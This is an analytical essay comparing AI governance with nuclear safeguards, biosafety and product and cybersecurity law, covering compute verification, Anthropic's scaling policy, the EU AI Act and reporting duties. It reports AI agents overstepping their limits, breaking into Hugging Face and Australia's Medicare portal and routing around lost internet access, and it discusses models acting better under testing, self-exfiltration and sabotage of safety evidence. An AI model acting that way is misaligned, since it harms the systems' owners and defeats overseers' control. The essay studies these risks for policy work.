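Several proposals for international AI rules start from the nuclear example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature and finds that nuclear models are prominent in discussions of safety standards, monitoring and verification. Others look to the international civil aviation body, the United Nations' climate panel or the physics laboratory CERN. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) treats the NPT and the chemical weapons treaty as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections.

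*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI counterparts of the IAEA and the NPT. It argues that the AI agency could start small, because the IAEA's first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The IAEA now has 178 members and carries out intrusive inspections.

Under the NPT, states also get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers making access to AI conditional in a similar way. It also draws on the IAEA's "special inspections", which the agency can start when routine ones don't give it enough information.

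### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks have been much more modest than these proposals. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the wider talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

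VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes analysts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. A likely trigger for such a report is an AI agent that gets into computers in either country without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

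The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and have each side alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

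The aims Bessent listed do not include inspections. The closest nuclear precedent for the channel is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl. It requires a state to warn others when radiation might reach them, but it does not let anyone inspect the state's reactors. A promise about military decisions would be even harder to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

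An AI version of the IAEA seems some way off. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China still disagree over American limits on chip exports.

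### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Critics of an IAEA for AI object that software is intangible, so inspectors would have nothing to count. According to the 2025 proposal for an AI agency and treaty, this is true of a finished model but not of its development, which needs very expensive equipment and a lot of energy.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out in detail how inspectors could use AI chips for accounting. They considered alternatives, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find easily. Adapting a framework of the IAEA's, they would have organisations declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then ask four questions:

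- Did the declared computing happen as described?
- Did it obey the rules?
- Did anyone use the declared chips for something else?
- Does anyone have large groups of undeclared chips?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If they would detect unreported work on declared chips 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the state will build a hidden data centre, and the system's overall detection rate will be 30%.

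Accounting for chips has some of the same difficulties as accounting for plutonium. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, and inspectors use electricity meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the chip-days. If their estimate may be wrong by 5%, the company could hide 500,000 chip-days, enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period. That would be large enough to matter, because Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

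Two differences between nuclear material and AI make safeguards harder to apply to AI. Inspectors who doubt a figure for plutonium can weigh it again, but computing leaves nothing behind to measure. To check how a company used its computers, they would need records that the company can't alter, or would have to repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. Models can also be copied. Plutonium that a state moves to a bomb factory is missing from the plant, but a company that secretly gives a model's weights to an army still has them, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the transfer.

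AI also has no obvious equivalent of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, but better chips and algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given ability needs. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 1,000 chips today would have to fall to 125 in three years to prevent the same thing. Baker and colleagues think that enforcing a fixed limit forever is probably impossible. They suggest that verification could instead cover the most advanced models, giving others time to prepare defences before similar abilities spread. They add that someone would still have to show that a limit on computing, or a test score, addresses the harm that worries governments.

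Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI companies than for most nuclear plants. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, a company would declare its weights, data and code, which its security team is trying to protect. They propose that a computer both sides trust should check these and release only a small result, such as whether the company complied. The IAEA has a simpler version of this idea for plants with a commercially secret process, where inspectors can draw a balance area around the process and measure only what goes in and out.

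Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could use the last three fairly soon, but the technical ones need much more research. The six may be less independent than they look, because employees who were all loyal to the project would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

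### Who would have to accept inspection

Under the NPT, nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection, so they are inspected least. Two of them, the United States and China, matter most for AI because they have the leading AI companies, and an AI treaty with the same rule would do little to restrain them. Baker and colleagues point to another precedent, the arms control agreements under which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

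Enforcement is another weak point. The IAEA mainly reports apparent violations to governments, usually through the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that agreements are hard to enforce when relations between major powers are tense, and that industry might gain too much influence over an AI agency.

There may also be little time to build similar institutions for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, and cites the researcher Haydn Belfield as acknowledging that AI institutions might also take "years or decades". Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful because severe shocks, such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, can produce quick cooperation even between rivals.

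### A reactor has no goals

INSAG-24 attributes accidents to nature, equipment failure and human mistakes, and malicious acts to people who try to get round protective measures. Safeguards also treat governments as possible wrongdoers. Nuclear safety, security and safeguards don't cover a reactor that tries to get round its own protections, because reactors can't do this. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can try to get round theirs.

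The closest parallel to AI is the nuclear industry's treatment of insiders. INSAG-24 notes that measures against human error also make an insider's attack harder, and that measures against insiders also help prevent human error. The same is probably true of many AI systems. But nuclear managers can assume that most of their employees are not conspiring with one another, which is a poor assumption about copies of one model.

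This gap also weakens the AI version of safeguards. Nuclear inspectors suspect that a state may give them false records. With AI, an honest government could pass on false records from an honest company if the company's AI agents had altered them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government or cloud provider could reasonably be expected to notice violations on its territory or computers first, so a failure to report them could indicate complicity. But if a model hid its actions, an innocent host would look complicit.

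Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, divides the incidents that a US–China channel might cover into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks. She would presumably count a break-in by misaligned agents as an accident. That makes sense for diplomats, because a government that finds an intruder in its hospitals urgently needs to know whether a rival government sent it.

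The nuclear safeguards method called "acquisition path analysis" can be applied to AI without deciding whether a model is malicious. For each state, the IAEA lists the technically plausible steps the state could take to obtain material for a bomb, and the agency's definition of the method excludes any judgement about the state's intentions. An AI developer could similarly list the steps by which a model could obtain other people's logins, unapproved computing power or a copy of its own weights outside the company, and then monitor each step. The developer would have to revise the list for each new model, because a more capable model might manage steps that earlier ones could not.

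## Biosafety and biosecurity as a precedent

Biologists who handle dangerous microbes also distinguish accidents from theft. A thief can copy microbes and AI models, but not plutonium. Someone who takes a drop from a flask of bacteria leaves the flask looking full and can grow more from the drop. If the bacteria divide every half hour and have enough food, one cell could have about 17 million descendants within 12 hours.

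Biosafety protects people from pathogens, while laboratory biosecurity guards pathogens against theft and misuse. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. It defines biosecurity as protecting, controlling and accounting for biological material and related equipment, skills and data.

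The short definitions follow the direction criterion. The intent criterion usually gives the same answer, but WHO also counts accidental loss as a biosecurity matter. If a courier leaves a box of virus samples on a train, nobody meant any harm, yet the material is out of its owner's control. (Farmers and ecologists use "biosecurity" differently, for keeping out pests and invasive species.)

### Biosafety levels

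Laboratories commonly sort their work into four biosafety levels. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical microbe | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Basic good practice, such as washing hands and not eating at the bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, warning signs, and a ventilated cabinet for steps that could create a spray |
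| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all open work with the microbe, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply or sealed glove boxes, a shower on the way out, and an isolated zone |

Biosafety levels reflect how a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether doctors can treat the illness, but not how useful the microbe would be to an attacker. Most research on tuberculosis bacteria requires level 3, but they are not among the "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that American law puts under special security controls. Anthrax bacteria are in the most tightly controlled group of select agents, although a hospital may test a patient's sample for them at level 2. A single scale therefore could not rank both microbes correctly for safety and for security.

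### An accident and an attack

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore that September, in Taipei in December and in Beijing the following spring. The Taipei researcher caught it while cleaning up a spill in a level 4 laboratory, so even the strictest containment level depends on people following procedure. In Beijing, one infected researcher passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, and the outbreak infected nine people in all. Investigators suspected that staff had handled virus they wrongly believed they had killed.

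In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which relatively few laboratories held, and turning them into a fine, dry powder took skill. The FBI matched rare genetic variants in the spores to a flask at an army research institute in Maryland, and concluded that the microbiologist in charge of the flask, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him.

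The case against Ivins remains open to doubt. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The evidence that the sender had worked in such a laboratory is stronger, because an outsider would have needed both the strain and the expertise. If the FBI was right, better containment would not have stopped Ivins, because he was the flask's custodian and was authorized to enter the laboratory.

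### Measures that help both, and measures that clash

Some laboratory controls reduce the risk of both accidents and theft. A locked door keeps out thieves and untrained visitors who might infect themselves. Doctors can use an inventory to find out what an injured worker may have caught, and staff can use it to notice a missing vial, although it will not show that someone has taken a drop and grown more. WHO suggests having two employees remove material from storage together to reduce errors, which also makes it harder for one of them to steal.

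Using something less dangerous helps even more, because it poses little risk of infection to workers and is of little use to a thief. WHO advises researchers to consider weakened strains, harmless stand-ins for a virus, or computer analysis before they start a risk assessment.

Biosafety and biosecurity can conflict over warning signs. A sign naming the microbe behind a door helps a firefighter decide whether to go in, but it also helps a thief find it. Shared laboratory inventories raise the same problem. During an outbreak, scientists need to know who holds samples so that they can develop tests, but thieves could use the same list. WHO recommends treating the inventory of the most dangerous material as sensitive and giving only a few people access to it. A laboratory could similarly put a hazard symbol and an emergency telephone number on the door and give the microbe's name only to the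 fire service.

WHO lists other conflicts of this kind, such as whether to publish the lessons of an accident and when to put site security ahead of containment in an emergency. It advises institutions to weigh the risks and plan for such cases, but gives no general order of priority.

### One system for both

In 2019 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 35001, which combines biosafety and biosecurity under the name "biorisk management". EVS's *Improving biosecurity with first International Standard for biorisk management* (2020) describes it as the first international standard on the subject. The standard built on a 2008 European agreement. ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019) sets out a process for identifying, assessing, controlling and monitoring the risks of hazardous biological materials, and applies to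 any organisation that works with, stores or transports them.

ISO added guidance on applying the standard in January 2026. According to ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, the guidance has laboratories choose controls in layers, beginning with removing the hazard and ending with protective equipment. This order comes from workplace safety and only partly suits security, because removing the hazard also prevents its theft but wearing gloves does not.

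WHO also calls biosafety and biosecurity inseparable, and expects one committee at each institution to review both. It still keeps two risk assessments, and if one identifies especially dangerous work, the institution should carry out or review the other. A biosafety assessment combines likelihood with severity, whereas a biosecurity assessment may set likelihood aside and look mainly at the consequences, because a possible thief's intentions are hard to judge.

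### Research that strained both categories

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to learn which mutations people monitoring the virus in the wild should treat as warning signs. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a microbe a new or stronger property.

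The experiments fell under both biosafety and biosecurity, but neither dealt with them fully. A leak might have started a pandemic instead of infecting one worker. A published method could also help an attacker who never came near the laboratory, which freezer locks cannot prevent. Biosafety and biosecurity staff usually ask how to protect a microbe that a laboratory already has, but the main question about these experiments was whether anybody should make the microbe.

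American policy now settles that question for some experiments. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, defines biosafety and biosecurity separately but applies one ban to work that threatens either. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's effect and recreating an extinct pathogen. Work that might produce such an outcome can receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed it. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit ban of its kind.

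The ban does not cover privately funded work, which the government says it would need new legislation to stop. It also excludes purely computational research, such as designing a microbe on a computer, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. The policy applies to such a design once someone proposes to make it.

The policy replaces four earlier ones, issued between 2012 and 2024, and moves from lists to judgements about risk. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against such work, welcomes the change because no list can cover everything researchers might try. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund. Infection Control Today's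 *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports worries that the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The wording on probability is vague, which matters when the possible harm is large. An experiment "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. Suppose experts see a one-in-1,000 chance that an experiment will create a virus that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, yet a reviewer could reasonably call the outcome highly unlikely and let the work proceed.

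The government gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to laboratories. Another passage allows departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic based the "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) on biosafety levels. A more capable model would need stronger protections, as Ebola needs stronger barriers than *Salmonella*. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

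Anthropic gave its levels a Deployment Standard, meant to stop customers from using a model to cause catastrophic harm, and a Security Standard, meant to stop thieves from taking the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) still lists its October 2024 plans for level 3 on its policy page. The deployment plans included filters on requests and answers, later checks of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The security plans included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, and using fake weights to expose intruders.

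Under the direction criterion, the two standards resemble biosafety and biosecurity. Under the intent criterion, both are mainly about security, despite the name "AI Safety Level", because both guard against people who mean harm. Anthropic also allowed one standard to be raised without the other, so a model could need better protection against theft before it needed stricter filters. This avoids the kind of difficulty that arises in ranking tuberculosis and anthrax on one scale.

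The anthrax case also shows a gap in the Security Standard. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that level 3 had to withstand. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Its plans still included a programme against insider threats, but the standard probably would not have required protection against an expert in the position of the flask's custodian.

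Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

| | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 | Level 3 or stronger |
| Use of the levels | Protections for present and future models | A label for protections on existing models |
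| Requirements for more capable models | Specific lists of controls | A strong argument that the risk is low |
| If protections are not ready | Do not train or deploy | A commitment to delay only in stated situations |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

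Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Defenders of gain-of-function research can similarly argue that someone abroad will do the experiment anyway. The American government has still banned funding for it and encourages other countries to stop too. But a government can bind every laboratory it funds, whereas a company can bind only itself. Anthropic's argument therefore also supports outside rules, and the policy recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

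Anthropic dropped its lists of future controls because it found them "overly rigid", much as WHO and the American government now prefer judgements about risk. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on the levels. The more flexible approach makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector can see whether a laboratory has two sets of doors but has to be an expert to tell whether an argument is strong. The policy partly makes up for this by requiring regular risk reports, with outside review when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

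### What carries over to AI

Laboratory practice supports managing safety and security together but assessing them separately. A single committee can notice when a safety measure weakens security, such as a warning sign that shows a thief where pathogens are kept. Separate assessments make it less likely that a safety measure, such as wearing gloves, will be counted as protection against theft. An AI company could similarly have one body approve a release after separate studies of what customers could do with the model and who might steal it. Deliberate releases from laboratories are so rare that it is hard to show that a merged system prevents more harm.

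The analogy is weakest for containment, because pathogens do not plan. A standard high-efficiency air filter stops at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, and a virus cannot look for a way around it. Microbes do adapt, for example by becoming resistant to drugs, but through mutation and selection, not choice. Engineers can therefore match each barrier to a known route of infection. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found a new route to the internet within days of losing the old ones.

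A model is also harder to assign to the right level than a microbe. Biologists can classify a microbe by the illnesses it has caused, whereas a model may behave better when it is being tested. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

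The rewritten policy adds the danger of sabotage by the AI systems that a company relies on, which has no counterpart in biosafety. A biosafety committee has to check laboratory records for mistakes and dishonesty by staff, but the pathogens being studied cannot falsify those records. AI systems might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider whether it has manipulated the evidence.

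## Which regulators and agencies handle which part

A laboratory can put one committee in charge of both biosafety and biosecurity, but governments mostly split the equivalent work between two kinds of body from different legal traditions.

Product-safety law makes the maker responsible for a product's safety. Before selling a pressure tank in the European Union, for example, the maker must identify its hazards, design against them and document the work. For larger tanks, an independent inspection body must also check this work. The maker then attaches the CE mark, a declaration that the product meets EU rules. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order recalls.

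Cybersecurity agencies generally don't approve products before sale. They publish advice, put people who find flaws in touch with people who can fix them, and respond to break-ins. Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example. Two security companies had used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and had coordinated with its developers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cybersecurity agency, then told organisations to find out where they used PHP and install the fixes. Every version released in the previous decade had at least one of the flaws. Cybersecurity agencies expect such discoveries, although a defect in every tank sold for ten years would be a scandal.

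### Product law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly product law. The maker of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply, must manage the system's risks, document it and attach the CE mark. Makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance. AI inside a product that already needs an outside check, as many medical devices do, goes through that check.

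Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both robustness and cybersecurity but separates them by cause. One paragraph requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the next requires resilience to unauthorised third parties who try to change how the system behaves, for example by poisoning its training data. This is close to the intent criterion and, like it, has no clear place for misalignment. A misaligned system is not a third party, so its maker would have to treat the misalignment as a fault.

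Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

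The code's "Safety and Security" chapter roughly follows the direction criterion. Its safety measures limit what a model does to the world, and its security measures mainly protect the weights from theft. But the security measures also cover insider threats, including models that copy out their own weights or commit sabotage. European developers who follow the code therefore already have to plan for the kind of insider threat that Pistillo and colleagues want American agencies to recognise.

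An "omnibus" law of July 2026 changed the timetable. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover and 2 December 2027 for the other group. Article 15 has little practical effect until those dates, and neither does Article 73, which requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents.

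The rules for general-purpose models kept their original schedule. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems.

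### Cybersecurity as a condition of sale

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies product law to cybersecurity. From 11 December 2027, makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network will need a CE mark that also covers cybersecurity, and must handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists medical devices, motor vehicles and aviation products, which have their own regulators, among the exemptions.

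One part of the CRA that started early has, since 11 September 2026, required makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting the products' security. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a remedy for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

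The CRA divides the work between security agencies and product-safety regulators. Reports go to national incident-response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) described the platform as live in mid-September. Market surveillance authorities, the same kind of inspectors who check tanks, enforce the reporting duty.

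The reporting duty depends unusually heavily on intent. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly found flaw triggers it only if there is evidence that someone has exploited the flaw maliciously. An early warning about a severe incident must also indicate whether the maker suspects unlawful or malicious acts. A company whose product had let in another developer's misaligned agent would struggle to make that judgment on the first day, and Hugging Face guessed wrong about its own intruder.

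The CRA treats a downloaded app as a product, along with any remote computing that the app needs and its maker controls, but not software that people reach only through a browser. The Act therefore seems to cover a chatbot's phone app but not the same chatbot in a browser.

### What medical devices teach

American medical-device law shows how long product regulators can take to consider attackers. Since 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has classified devices by risk and required evidence before it allows the riskier ones on sale. That evidence covered whether a device worked and what happened when it failed. In 2008 a team led by Daniel Halperin and Kevin Fu used radio equipment to reprogram an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, and made it deliver a shock. The device was intact and had been built to the standards of the time.

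The FDA's 2014 guidance on medical device cybersecurity was not binding, but a statute signed in December 2022 made cybersecurity a legal requirement. Makers of devices that run software and can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including coordinated disclosure, and a list of the device's software components. The statute applies to applications filed since March 2023, so older devices can stay in use without meeting it.

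Security repairs can also reduce safety. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 American pacemakers that an attacker within radio range could have reprogrammed. On earlier experience, 0.003% of updates would stop the device working altogether, which is

465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14 pacemakers

if everyone had the update. The regulator knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed this way. It advised patients and doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit. The FDA could estimate the accidents but not the attacks, and it left the balance to each doctor and patient.

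### The United States

Developers don't need approval from a federal agency before releasing an AI model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, tests models when developers agree to it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns about security flaws and helps organisations after an attack. Sector regulators remain responsible for the products they already oversee. For example, the FDA handles diagnostic software, and the road safety agency NHTSA handles self-driving cars.

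States have started to regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers security as well as safety. It includes the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, if either kills or injures someone, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Large developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting limit, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

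The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord uses outside inspection, as product-safety law does, but gives no regulator the power to act on the auditor's findings.

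### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both set up AI Safety Institutes after the 2023 Bletchley summit, and both renamed them in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

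Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It still tests models with their developers' cooperation and still cannot order a company to do anything. It also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Under the intent criterion, misalignment is a safety problem, so the institute kept one of the main safety topics when it dropped "safety" from its name. "Security" in the new name is closer in meaning to "national security" than to "computer security".

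The Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security." The department told the center to work on voluntary standards, test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules the department considered burdensome. The center remained inside NIST and kept its role in voluntary testing, so its purpose changed more than its methods.

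Australia opened a new AI Safety Institute after its allies had dropped that name. The institute monitors, tests and analyses new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). The British institute does similar work, even though their names imply different jobs.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare portal's server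 through the public interface. It read some program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Date (Australian time) | Who learned of it | Duty behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as the agent got in | None could start |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, reviewing old test and training runs | None to tell anyone outside |
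| 10 September | An inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, meant for tip-offs from the public | None; OpenAI chose to write |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff, in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's own procedures |
| About 15 September | ASD, after Services Australia had investigated for four days | The government's reporting rules |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator | The government's reporting rules |
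| 24 September | The public, from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | None |

Accounts that date the break-in to 18 June use American time. Of the 97 days between the break-in and the announcement, up to 54 passed before OpenAI noticed, at least 29 more before it sent its email, and another 14 while the email moved through the Australian government. A 72-hour reporting deadline, counted from when OpenAI documented the incident, would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, and faster detection could have saved more time.

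OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged they could choose whether to tell anyone. New Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But that duty cannot start until the victim knows about the intrusion, and here only OpenAI, whose bot broke in, knew. Australia's privacy law also requires notice of some breaches, but only those involving personal information.

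In April 2026, before the breach, the Australian Government still planned to base its approach to AI on existing laws like these, according to its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

### What the October hearing showed

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports two legally relevant admissions. Kwon said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted more facts, and he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

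He also explained that the warning went to an inbox for tip-offs because staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works this way, but it suits somebody who has only found a vulnerability, and OpenAI's agent had already used one to read the files. The email was headed as a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff triaged it as one.

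Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and will notify people before it fully understands an incident. The week before, the company had reported another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. This is some evidence of better practice, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and one case cannot show how it would behave a year later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

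OpenAI and the government never agreed on what to call the event. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, says OpenAI described it as a "new kind of cyber incident" but not a hack or an attack. The government said a "rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" its websites. As with Hugging Face, the breach was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security failure at Services Australia under the direction criterion, but neither classification required anyone to report it.

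### Criminal law without a criminal

Criminal law on hacking depends on intent, so it is hard to apply to an agent that nobody told to break in. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

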